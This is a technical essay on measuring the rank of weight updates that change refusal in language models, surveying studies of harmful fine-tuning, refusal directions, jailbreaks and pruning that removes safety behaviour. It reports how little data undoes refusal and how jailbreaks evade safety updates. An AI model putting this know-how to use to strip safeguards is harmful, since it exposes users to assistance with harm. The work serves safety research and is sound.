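# The low-rank structure of fine-tuning weight updates that change refusal in language models

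## What is a fine-tuning update, and when does it change refusal?

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers mostly arranged in a few hundred matrices, store what it has learned. Fine-tuning changes these weights by training the finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The update to a weight matrix, ΔW, is the matrix after fine-tuning minus the matrix before. Anyone with both copies of the model can compute ΔW, which is a matrix of the same shape as the original, and analyze it with linear algebra.

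Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with, say, theft or harassment, and later fine-tuning can weaken that training, on purpose or by accident. In many of the weight updates that do this, a few directions account for much of the change and the rest account for little, so the update has a low effective rank. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, and the effective rank leaves out directions that contribute almost nothing.) This pattern could come from the training method, so it doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning altered one simple thing inside the model.

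### The matrices and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Every token has a vector, usually several thousand numbers long, that runs through the whole stack. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A block reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a result back in.

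Attention uses four matrices to move information between tokens. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens feed into the current one. The model compares the current token's query vector with the earlier tokens' key vectors and turns the scores into weights. The value matrix extracts what each of those tokens passes on, and the output matrix writes the weighted mixture into the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that where the information comes from and what gets carried over can be considered separately. An update to the query matrix can therefore have a quite different effect from an update to the output matrix, even if the two updates have identical singular values.

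The MLP block works on each token separately. In most recent open models it has three matrices and computes

W_down( φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x ),

where x is the block's input from the stream, φ is a fixed non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The up and gate matrices both expand the input into a much longer vector. The down matrix compresses the product and writes it back.

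That makes seven matrices per layer. Five of them (query, key, value, up, gate) read from the residual stream, and two (output, down) write to it. This distinction matters when interpreting a direction in an update. A singular direction σuvᵀ reads along v and writes along u, but only v is in the residual stream for an up matrix, and only u is for a down matrix.

### Which checkpoint minus which?

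A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and a chat model usually passes through several. Pre-training on a large body of text gives the base model. Instruction tuning makes it follow requests, and safety training makes it refuse harmful ones. After release, somebody may fine-tune it again for a purpose of their own. Each step has its own update:

- ΔW_instruct = W_instruct − W_base
- ΔW_safety = W_safety − W_instruct
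- ΔW_further = W_further − W_safety

Papers compute "the safety update" from different pairs of checkpoints. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, define it as the safety-trained weights minus the instruction-tuned ones. They could compute this exactly in small models trained on artificial data, but when they checked their findings on Meta's Llama models, they compared the chat versions with the pre-trained versions, which gives ΔW_instruct + ΔW_safety. *Safe LoRA* (2024) and *CSULoRA* (2026), two methods for protecting refusal during later fine-tuning, also start from the difference between a chat or instruct model and its base. This choice is practical because developers tend to publish those two checkpoints, but the difference typically combines the effects of training for instruction following, human preferences and safety, as *Safety Measurements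 for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains. Its largest directions may therefore have more to do with holding a conversation than with refusing a request.

Other groups train the second checkpoint themselves. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, trained the base model LLaMA-2-7B on human preference data and subtracted the base weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, fine-tuned reasoning models on harmful requests paired with refusals and subtracted the original reasoning model's weights, which comes much closer to isolating the change in refusal. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, define ΔW as the weights after harmful fine-tuning minus those of the aligned model. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) distinguishes three updates: base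 to aligned, aligned to harmful, and aligned to a version with extra mathematics training. It also uses the first update, with its sign reversed, as a reference for undoing alignment.

The rank of an update means little without knowing which pair of checkpoints it was computed from. When two updates are added, the rank of the result can be as high as the sum of their ranks, so a small refusal update can be hard to detect when it is combined with a large instruction-tuning update.

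### When refusal changes

Fine-tuning on data that weakens refusal is called harmful fine-tuning, even if the effect is unintended. It can take very little data. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six aligned checkpoints on a hundred harmful examples each, refusal rates on harmful prompts fell from between 0.91 and 1.00 to between 0.00 and 0.06. Five examples were enough for Llama-3.1-8B, but neither five nor ten were enough for OLMo-2-13B.

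Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training examples are harmless. Perin and colleagues fine-tuned their aligned model on several datasets and measured how often it then gave harmful answers to harmful prompts. The rate was 63% after training on an explicitly harmful dataset, 52% after Dolly and 32% after Alpaca, which are both ordinary instruction datasets, and 11% after grade-school mathematics. A dataset's purpose is therefore a poor guide to whether its update changes refusal, and finding out requires testing the model.

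### LoRA, and what "rank 1" means

Full fine-tuning trains every entry of the weight matrices and puts no limit on the rank of the update. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which many of the experiments on refusal use. It freezes the original matrix W, of size d × k, and trains two thin matrices beside it:

ΔW = (α/r) BA,

where B is d × r, A is r × k, and α is a constant that sets the scale. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the update is zero when training begins.

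The rank of this product cannot exceed r. Multiplying an input x by A gives r numbers, which become the coefficients of B's r columns, so every output is a mixture of the same r columns. After training, the product's rank can be less than r.

With r = 1, A shrinks to a single row a and B to a single column b, and the update does this to an input:

ΔW x = α (a · x) b.

The dot product a · x is one number per token, and it is large when the token's vector lines up with a. The adapter then adds b in proportion to that number, so a is the read direction and b is the write direction. In the update's singular value decomposition, v is a scaled to length one, u is b scaled to length one, and σ is α times the product of the lengths of a and b. Flipping the signs of both a and b leaves the update unchanged, so u and v are determined only up to a shared sign flip.

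*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) studies nearly the smallest possible case, rank-1 adapters that each change one up matrix in one layer. The read vector has 5,120 entries and the write vector has 17,408, so each adapter trains 22,528 numbers to change a matrix of about 89 million. The write vector is added to the MLP's inner vector, where the gate rescales each entry by an amount that depends on the token before the down matrix carries the result into the residual stream. Because of this rescaling, a rank-1 change to an up matrix does not add exactly one fixed direction to the stream.

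LoRA gives every adapted matrix its own pair A and B, and r is the rank of each pair's product, not of the change to the whole network. Most "rank-1 adapters" therefore contain many rank-1 updates. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, adapted all seven matrices in every layer of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Their rank-1 adapter has 448 components, each producing one scalar per token. It closed 73% to 90% of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one on three reasoning benchmarks.

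Those components respond to varied things. Ward and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a set of activations as a larger set of rarely active features, on the 448 scalars and got roughly 2,000 features. Some activate on hesitation words such as "Hmm", others on pieces of the formula for the volume of a sphere. These descriptions are somewhat uncertain, because a language model both wrote and graded them, and attempts to steer the model with the adapter's directions were inconclusive. Still, the adapter does not seem to be a single mechanism, even though its rank is 1 in every matrix it modifies.

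### How researchers count refusals

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to look for stock phrases. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, count a reply as a refusal if it contains a string such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Lee and colleagues look for such phrases in the first 400 characters. They also require a perplexity below 50 under the original model, which excludes most gibberish. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. Their filter still lets through loops that repeat a refusal phrase, because repetition is highly predictable and so has low perplexity.

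To check whether a reply would help anyone do harm, researchers give the prompt and the reply to a judge, usually another language model, because phrase matching cannot measure this. Llama Guard, a Meta model trained to label content as safe or unsafe, is a common choice, and both groups report its labels as a separate score.

Lee and colleagues had both a phrase match and a Llama Guard label for 91,090 replies to harmful prompts, and the two methods disagreed on 9,653 of them, or 10.6%. In 8,917 of those cases, the reply contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, one fine-tuned Llama model repeated the request and added that this is highly illegal and unethical. That reply contains no listed phrase, and it would not help anyone steal the data. The other 736 replies contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard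 rated them unsafe.

An error rate of a tenth is harder to tolerate because it isn't the same everywhere. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues repeated the harmful fine-tuning with roughly the lower half of OLMo-2-13B's layers held fixed. Phrase matching showed no increase in refusal, with rates of 0.00 to 0.02 without the restriction and 0.00 to 0.01 with it. However, the share of replies that Llama Guard rated unsafe dropped from 0.89–0.95 to 0.23–0.63. Refusal and safety are different measurements, so subtracting an unsafe rate from one doesn't give the refusal rate. The percentages from Perin and colleagues above, for instance, are judge verdicts and aren't directly comparable with phrase-matching scores.

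Refusal needs to be measured separately on harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate on AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions. Lee and colleagues therefore also test on the safe half of XSTest, which consists of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. One of their attempts to repair a damaged model raised its refusal rate on harmful prompts to 0.98, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts was 0.66.

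### Two readings of a low-rank update

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream of each of 13 open chat models that controlled refusal. Removing it sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. If refusal depends on one direction in the activations, an update that changes refusal should plausibly need only a few directions in the weights.

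I call this the mechanism reading. A mechanism is an identifiable computation that detects something in the input and causes a particular change in the output. A singular direction has the right form for one, because v would detect signs of a harmful request and u would push the output towards declining. Xue and Mirzasoleiman lean towards this reading. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse, using adapters of several ranks, and rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance of safety and reasoning. They take this to suggest that safety alignment is "inherently low-rank" and offer the refusal direction as a possible explanation. Perin and colleagues hypothesize something related, that later fine-tuning erodes safety by counteracting the largest singular directions of the alignment update.

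On the procedure reading, the low rank comes from the training method. A rank-1 adapter produces rank-1 updates whatever the task, and a small rank is enough for many tasks unrelated to refusal. Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries. They got 73.4% accuracy with a rank-1 update to each of the model's 192 query and value matrices, and 73.5% at rank 64. They took the result as a sign that the updates themselves have a low "intrinsic rank", though they did not expect this to hold for every task.

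The best evidence for the procedure reading comes from the same paper that calls safety alignment low-rank. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman used full fine-tuning on the 14-billion-parameter model, the stable rank of the update, a rough count of its substantial directions, was about 40 to 100 in most layers. So training can install refusal with one direction per matrix, but it uses more when the method allows it. LoRA and full fine-tuning also change different parts of the weight space. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the directions of safety updates with the main directions of the model's own weights and found overlaps typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* found no subspace that was involved in safety but not in useful training, so the leading directions may not be specific to safety.

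If a low-rank update reflects one mechanism, its main directions should reappear with a different adapter or optimizer, and removing them should affect refusal and little else. If it reflects the training procedure, its rank should change with the adapter, the optimizer and the length of training even when the refusal rate doesn't, and updates for unrelated tasks should look similar. An update could also reflect both, with one direction that detects harmful requests and several others that result from how the optimizer works.

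## How is the rank of an update measured?

Any matrix has a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits it into a sum of rank-1 pieces. For an update it is

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_q u_q v_qᵀ,

where q is the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 run from largest to smallest. The vectors vᵢ all have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the uᵢ. Each term is one singular direction. When the layer receives an input x, the update adds

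ΔW x = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · x) uᵢ

to its output. Each direction therefore acts like a rank-1 adapter, reading along vᵢ and writing along uᵢ.

The list of singular values of ΔW is called its spectrum. The squares of these values add up to the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. This total is called the update's energy, and its square root is the Frobenius norm.

If a rank-16 adapter's update has σ₁ = 4 and fifteen other singular values of 1, its energy is 4² + 15 × 1² = 31, and the first direction holds 16/31 of it, or 52%. The first direction is well defined apart from its sign. The other fifteen are tied, so any rotated set of fifteen directions in the same subspace fits equally well, and none is uniquely "the second direction". Near-ties cause a similar problem because a small change to the matrix can mix the directions involved.

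### Keeping only the top directions

To find out how many directions matter, researchers often truncate the update, keeping the first k terms of the sum and dropping the rest. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of rank k or less is closer to ΔW in either the Frobenius norm or the spectral norm. The spectral norm is a matrix's largest singular value, or equivalently the longest output it can produce from an input of length one. The remaining distance is the square root of the energy in the dropped directions in the Frobenius norm, and σₖ₊₁ in the spectral norm.

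The two norms can give quite different errors for the same truncation. If we keep only the first direction of the example, the Frobenius error is √15 ≈ 3.9 out of √31 ≈ 5.6, or about 70%. The spectral error is 1 out of 4, or 25%. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020), a survey of fast matrix algorithms, uses the spectral norm almost exclusively. Energy shares, however, are based on the Frobenius norm.

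Neither norm measures how much a model's behaviour changes. The theorem is about a single matrix, and a refusal rate also depends on which inputs reach that matrix and what later layers do with its outputs. A direction with 1% of the energy could make the model refuse, while one with 50% might only change its tone. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* provides evidence that energy alone doesn't determine effect. Its experiments kept only the part of a fine-tuning update that lay inside a chosen subspace. When the retained energy was equal, the parts inside the leading directions of the alignment update had more effect on both mathematics accuracy and harmful answers than the parts inside random subspaces.

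### Formulas for counting directions

Several measures summarize the spectrum as a single number, which is easier to compare across layers and models. The table gives their values for the example and approximate values for a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix of random noise.

| Measure | Formula | Example | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | number of σᵢ above zero | 16 | 5,120 |
| 99%-energy rank | smallest k with σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ 0.99 Σσᵢ² | 16 | 3,950 |
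| Entropy-based effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 14.2 | 4,100 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 3.55 | 2,560 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.94 | 1,280 |
| Top-2 energy share | (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Σσᵢ² | 55% | 0.16% |

The textbook definition of rank is the algebraic rank, but Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) point out in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that a tiny perturbation can change it. Suppose a developer merges a rank-16 adapter into a model and saves the result as 16-bit numbers. Rounding slightly shifts many of the entries, so the difference between the original and merged checkpoints will usually have full rank, or close to it.

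Jain and colleagues avoid this by counting how many top directions it takes to reach 99% of the energy, which they call the "empirical rank". The example has an empirical rank of 16, because the first 15 directions hold only 30/31, or 96.8%, of the energy. The cut-off is a choice, and at 90% the empirical rank would be 13.

The entropy-based measure comes from signal processing. In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli convert the singular values into proportions of their sum and take the exponential of the proportions' Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a total is spread. In the example, the proportions are 4/19 and fifteen times 1/19, so the entropy is 2.65 and the effective rank is exp(2.65), or 14.2. Because the formula uses σ rather than σ², small singular values contribute a lot to the result. Using energy shares (proportions of σ²) gives 7.4, so it's worth checking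 which version a paper uses. Paul (2026) uses the original version in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, a study that tries to infer an adapter's training objective from its weights.

The participation ratio is one divided by the sum of the squared energy shares. In the example, it is 31²/(256 + 15) = 961/271 = 3.55, not far from the 4.5 to 4.7 that Lee and colleagues measured for harmful fine-tunes with rank-16 adapters.

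The stable rank is one divided by the largest energy share, here 31/16 = 1.94. Ipsen and Saibaba show that it always lies between 1 and the algebraic rank, and that it can be far below the algebraic rank. If each singular value is half the one before, for instance, the stable rank stays below 4/3 however large the matrix is. The stable rank depends on the singular values after the first only through their total energy. An update with just two nonzero singular values, 4 and √15, therefore also has a stable rank of 1.94, although the example has sixteen. Their participation ratios differ, at 2.00 for the two-value update and 3.55 for the example.

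The stable rank, the participation ratio and the entropy-based rank share an interpretation. Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial on effective dimensionality, describes such an index as the equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance. If an update had five equal nonzero singular values, each measure would be 5. When the spectrum is uneven, the stable rank is always lowest, followed by the participation ratio, the entropy-based rank and the algebraic rank. The earlier example therefore has an "effective rank" of about 2 or about 14, depending on the formula.

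The algebraic rank of a sum of matrices cannot exceed the sum of their ranks, but Ipsen and Saibaba show that the stable rank of a sum can exceed the sum of the stable ranks. This matters when an update covers several stages of training. In one version of their example, the first matrix has one singular value of 20 and a hundred of 2, so its stable rank is 2. The second has one of 20 and a hundred of 1, so its stable rank is 1.25. Its singular directions are the same as the first matrix's, but with opposite sign. Adding the two cancels the dominant direction and leaves a hundred equal singular values, so the sum has a stable rank of 100. If a later stage of training undoes the main change made by an earlier one, the combined update can look much more complicated than either stage's update.

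### What noise looks like

Whether a stable rank is low depends on what we compare it with. One natural baseline is an m × n matrix whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers with variance s². Each entry contributes s² to the energy on average, so the expected total is mns². A standard result in random matrix theory puts the largest singular value near s(√m + √n) for large matrices. The stable rank is then approximately

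mn / (√m + √n)².

For a square n × n matrix, the noise baseline is n²/(4n) = n/4, which is 1,280 at a width of 5,120, a common width for models of about 14 billion parameters. The baseline also depends on the matrix's shape. It is about 2,150 for a 17,408 × 5,120 up matrix and about 490 for a 1,024 × 5,120 key matrix, a typical shape in recent models.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found stable ranks of 40 to 100 with full fine-tuning. A rank-16 adapter cannot have a stable rank of 50, but 50 is only about a twenty-fifth of the value for a 5,120-wide square matrix of noise. Whether these values count as low-rank therefore depends partly on what they are compared with.

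Very different spectra can have a stable rank of 50. The update could consist of fifty equal directions, or it could have one direction with 2% of the energy and the other 98% spread out like noise. In the second case, that one direction has about 26 times the energy of the largest direction we would expect from the noise. The participation ratio separates the two cases, at 50 for the first and about 1,290 for the second, and so would a plot of the singular values.

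The 99%-energy rank can mislead in the opposite way, because a little noise can make it large. Suppose one direction holds 98% of the energy and noise holds the remaining 2%. Reaching 99% requires half of the noise energy, which takes about 930 more directions in a 5,120-wide square matrix. The stable rank of the same matrix is 1.02.

A rank below the Gaussian baseline is weak evidence about refusal. It shows only that the update is not random, and almost any training leaves some structure in an update. An update from harmless fine-tuning with the same settings is a more demanding comparison.

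### How many directions does a behaviour need?

These formulas use only the spectrum, but finding the smallest sufficient rank also requires running the model. Researchers truncate the update in every matrix to its top k directions, add the truncated updates to the starting weights, and measure the model's behaviour. They repeat this for different values of k and take the lowest one that reproduces the effect of the full update within some tolerance.

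For safety training, Perin and colleagues define the rank of an update as the smallest k at which the rate of harmful answers is less than 0.01 above that of the fully aligned model. They measure this rate on 100 prompts, so the tolerance doesn't allow even one extra harmful answer. They call this k the "effective rank". Roy and Vetterli use the same name for their entropy-based measure, and Ipsen and Saibaba mention it as another name for stable rank.

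Their own data show how badly the shared name can mislead. For the LLaMA-2-7B model with the most alignment data, the effective rank in their sense was 6. Someone used to the spectral measures might conclude that six directions hold nearly all of the update. But Perin and colleagues also report what fraction of the update's Frobenius norm lies in its top directions, averaged over the matrices. Squaring those fractions gives rough energy shares:

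| Top directions kept | Share of the norm | Approximate energy share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.610 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.805 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 0.964 | 93% |

Ten directions held only about 15% of the energy, and even 2,000, nearly half of the 4,096 available in most of the model's matrices, did not reach 99% on average. The same update therefore has an "effective rank" of 6 by behaviour and more than 2,000 by the 99% rule. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. If most of the energy can be removed without any measurable loss of safety, the removed part either does other things or does very little.

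We can't determine the smallest sufficient rank from the spectrum. In the example with σ₁ = 4, it would be 1 if the first direction carried the whole effect on refusal, and 16 if the effect depended on all fifteen small directions. The spectral statistics that Lee and colleagues tested also did not identify a related quantity, the number of top directions one must remove to repair a harmful fine-tune.

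The smallest sufficient rank depends on the prompts, the judge and the tolerance. It is also only an upper limit on the rank that the behaviour requires, because it considers only truncations of one particular update, in order of singular value, and a different matrix of lower rank might have the same effect. Adding directions may not always bring the behaviour closer to that of the full update, which is a reason to test ranks above the first one that passes.

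### Weighting the update by its inputs

A large singular value has little effect if the layer's inputs have almost no component along the corresponding v. Energy doesn't account for this, because it is proportional to the average squared size of ΔWx when x is equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations are far from evenly spread across directions. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), a paper on faster pre-training, describes how a few high-variance input directions can dominate when one chooses a weight update to produce a desired change in a layer's outputs.

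The remedy is to decompose the change in the outputs instead. Collect the inputs that a layer receives on some set of prompts as the columns of a matrix X, and let C = XXᵀ. The total squared change in the layer's outputs is

‖ΔWX‖² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) = ‖ΔWS‖²,

where S is any matrix with SSᵀ = C. The SVD of ΔWS therefore ranks directions by how much they change the outputs on those prompts. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) uses this to compress language models. It shows that truncating the SVD of WS, where W is a whole weight matrix, gives the best rank-k approximation of the layer's outputs, and it then multiplies by the inverse of S to get back to ordinary weights. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) explains the same weighting as a way to preserve a layer's output and not the weights themselves. The algebra doesn't change when ΔW takes the place of W.

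Weighting singular values by the typical size of the inputs along each read direction can greatly change the stable rank. The earlier update had σ₁ = 4 and fifteen singular values of 1. If the inputs' components along the sixteen read directions are uncorrelated, with typical size 0.1 along v₁ and 1 along the others, the weighted singular values are 0.4 and fifteen values of 1. The direction v₁ then has the smallest value instead of the largest, and the stable rank rises from 1.94 to 15.2. If the typical size along v₁ is 10 instead, its weighted value is 40 and the stable rank is 1.01.

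Ipsen and Saibaba prove that multiplying a matrix by a suitable invertible matrix can raise its stable rank to its algebraic rank or bring it arbitrarily close to 1. When the input components are correlated, the singular directions change too. *Frozen Cores Need Task Signal* (2026) notes that, for gradients, a similar weighting can change both the singular directions and their order.

The harmful and harmless prompts used to study refusal produce different inputs, so one ΔW has two weighted spectra, and a direction could be near the top of one and near the bottom of the other. Jain and colleagues use a simpler version of this idea. They scale each input a to length one and compute σᵢvᵢᵀa, separately for safe and unsafe inputs, to measure how strongly each direction acts on the input.

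A weighted measure reflects an update's effect on behaviour more closely, but it still measures only the change in one layer's output. Later layers can amplify a small change or cancel a large one.

### Averages over many matrices

A model has hundreds of updated matrices, and papers often report one average for all of them. If half of the matrices have a stable rank of 1 and half have a stable rank of 7, the average is 4, the same as if every matrix had a stable rank of 4.

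Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change its stable rank, participation ratio or entropy-based rank, so in a plain average, a matrix that training barely changed counts as much as one that it changed heavily. Weighting the average by energy helps, and reporting the size of each update alongside its rank helps more. Noise baselines also differ by matrix shape, which is another reason to keep query, key and MLP matrices separate.

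The way software stores the weights can affect the measured stable rank. Some models stack the query, key and value matrices in one large matrix. Ipsen and Saibaba show that part of a matrix can have a higher stable rank than the whole, which never happens with algebraic rank. If the value update has one very strong direction, the stacked update can have a low stable rank while the query update inside it has a high one.

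In a pilot experiment in Paul's study, averaging across layers hid a difference between two groups of adapters. Three adapters were trained on ordinary preferred responses and four on inverted harmlessness preferences, which taught the model to favour the harmful response. After 600 training steps, the average norm, stable rank and entropy-based rank of the inverted adapter were all within 4% of the ordinary adapters' mean. A simple classifier that used each layer's values separately still distinguished the two groups perfectly when tested on adapters left out of its training. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because there were only seven adapters and many features per adapter.

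## What does safety training change in the weights?

Much of the research on the structure of safety updates builds on a 2024 study by Jain and colleagues, who asked which inputs a safety update acts on and what it adds to the outputs. Released chat models are poorly suited to this question because developers rarely publish the checkpoint from just before safety training. They instead trained small models on an artificial language, which let them save that checkpoint and decide exactly which requests counted as unsafe.

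### An artificial language with unsafe requests

Whether a request is harmful usually depends on both the task and what it is applied to. Designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs is fine, but designing a bomb is not. Inputs in the artificial language likewise combine task tokens with the text tokens they apply to. Each task token represents a fixed one-to-one substitution on the vocabulary, and the correct answer to an input is its text after two such substitutions. A probabilistic grammar generates the text, using a tree of rules that expand symbols at random into other symbols until only tokens remain.

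To define harm, Jain and colleagues split the symbols at the grammar's third level into two groups. Of the ten tasks used in safety training, two are unsafe with text from either group and two are safe with both. The other six are safe with text from one group and unsafe with text from the other, so a model needs both the task and the text to classify every input correctly. The model refuses by outputting only a special null token, which stands in for the few stock phrases that chat models use to refuse.

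The models have about three million parameters, six layers and a residual stream 192 numbers wide. Each one learned the grammar and the tasks before receiving one of three kinds of safety training. In the formulas below, ℓ(y) is the usual training loss, which is high when the model gives the answer y a low probability. The preferred answer, which is the refusal when the input is unsafe, is y⁺, and the other answer is y⁻.

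- Supervised safety fine-tuning minimizes ℓ(y⁺).
- Unlearning minimizes ℓ(y⁺) − γℓ(y⁻), which also makes the unwanted answer less probable. The constant γ sets how much this second goal counts.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) also raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, but measures both changes relative to the instruction-tuned model.

All three taught the models to refuse almost every ordinary unsafe input. They differed more on jailbreaks, which are inputs built to get past safety training. The table gives results at the higher of two learning rates. The jailbreak columns show how much of the output carried out the instruction.

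| Method | Refusal of unsafe inputs | One safe and one unsafe task | Text from both groups | Task token not seen in safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.8% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 99.6% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 99.9% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

The unseen task tokens specify the same substitutions as the familiar ones, much like a harmful request written in a language that the safety data didn't include.

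### Where the update writes

Jain and colleagues focused on the update to the first MLP matrix in the last two layers, because the activations for safe and unsafe inputs were most clearly separated late in the network.

Their first test compares the update's write directions with those of the original matrix W. They took the top left singular vectors of W that hold 99% of its energy and treated the space they span as the outputs that W can produce. Each write direction u of the update splits into a part inside this space and a part outside it. The length of the outside part is the sine of the angle between u and the space, so it is 0 if W already writes along u and 1 if u is entirely new. The safety updates scored high, while a control model given further training in ordinary instruction following scored much lower.

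A high score is not surprising in itself, so the result to explain is the gap between the safety updates and a control of the same shape. The first MLP matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs span at most a quarter of the available dimensions. A random write direction would on average have at least three quarters of its squared length outside that span, which gives a sine of about 0.87 or more.

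The second MLP matrix is a harder test. It turns 768 numbers into 192, so W could in principle produce output in every direction, and the 99% cut-off excludes only the weakest directions. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern there. The safety updates in these models seem to produce output mostly in directions where the original matrices produced little.

### Which inputs the update reads

In the second test, Jain and colleagues calculated σᵢvᵢᵀa for each of the update's top 15 read directions vᵢ, using the scaled input a at the last text token, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. The values were close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. This contrast grew over the 10,000 steps of safety training and was clearer for DPO and unlearning than for supervised training.

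Successful jailbreaks produced values close to those of safe inputs. This suggests that they work because the update has little effect on them, so the model behaves much as it did before safety training.

The two tests suggest a mechanism in which the update responds to something that unsafe inputs share and pushes the layer's output in a direction that was previously little used. They do not show that refusal depends on the top direction, because the study's interventions on the weights change the whole update at once. Showing this would require removing only the top direction and measuring refusal again.

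In those interventions, Jain and colleagues replaced the weights with W + αΔW and varied α from 0 to 1.5, where α = 0 gives the instruction-tuned model and α = 1 gives the safety-trained one. The activations for safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart as α increased. For supervised training, values above 1 also reduced jailbreak success with little loss on safe inputs, but DPO and unlearning did not show this benefit. A larger α can therefore strengthen refusal beyond what training achieved, at least when the training was relatively weak. Scaling an update doesn't change its stable rank or participation ratio, so these interventions don't measure how many directions are involved.

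### One dominant direction in the activations

Jain and colleagues also computed the covariance matrix of the MLP activations for unsafe inputs after DPO training. Its largest singular value was about 62% of the nuclear norm, the sum of all the singular values, compared with 12% for safe inputs. The singular values of a covariance matrix are variances, so about 62% of the variance among unsafe activations lay along a single direction. This result describes the activations and does not measure the rank of ΔW, though the two are easy to confuse.

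This is a fact about activations, and weight updates of very different rank could produce it. Suppose the outputs of a linear layer are spread over 100 directions. Stretching them along one direction takes only a rank-1 update, but flattening them onto a line takes an update of rank at least 99, because it has to cancel the other 99 directions. Both updates would produce similar-looking covariance matrices.

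The measurements are closer to the stretching case, since training mainly increased the largest singular value. But the activations come after a non-linear function and also reflect changes in every earlier layer, so no single ΔW accounts for them. All unsafe inputs also had the same correct answer, a string of null tokens, which probably made their activations more alike than those of real harmful requests.

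### How much of this carries over to Llama?

Jain and colleagues repeated some of the tests on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using short prompts that pair an action with an object. Activations for safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in the chat versions, but not in the pre-trained Llama-2. The output directions of the weight difference between the chat and base models also lay mostly outside the output space of the base weights.

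That second result is weak evidence about safety training. Llama-2-7B's up and gate matrices map 4,096 inputs to 11,008 outputs, so even a random write direction would have a sine of about 0.79 or more. The difference also includes the effects of instruction tuning, and the instruction-following control exists only for the small models.

In the three models that Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied in *Watch the Weights*, most of the large directions in the instruct-minus-base weight difference seem to concern something other than refusal. They took the top 20 write directions of the difference in each attention output matrix and each MLP down matrix. A language model then labelled each direction by summarizing the texts whose activations aligned with it most and least. The word "refusal" appeared in 5.5% of the labels for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.6% for OLMo 7B, while "multilingual"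 appeared in 47% to 67%. These percentages are rough, because a direction can affect refusal without getting that label.

The finding most relevant to a refusal mechanism is that the update responds to unsafe inputs and hardly to safe ones. The evidence for this comes only from models with three million parameters, because the tests on Llama's weights did not examine which inputs the update responds to.

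### A low-rank part of W is not a low-rank ΔW

Other studies decompose the aligned weights themselves, though later work sometimes treats their results as if they concerned updates. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parts of Llama-2's chat weights that matter for safety. Their method, ActSVD, collects a layer's inputs X while the model is refusing and decomposes the outputs WX, without using an earlier checkpoint. They found that refusal depended heavily on a small part of the weights that mattered much less for general ability. The paper writes ΔW for a part taken out of W, which may have added to the confusion.

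The relation between the two decompositions is

W_after X = W_before X + ΔW X.

Wei and colleagues analyze a model's final weights, which are the sum of its weights before safety training and the update from safety training. The rank of the final weights doesn't determine the rank of the update, or vice versa.

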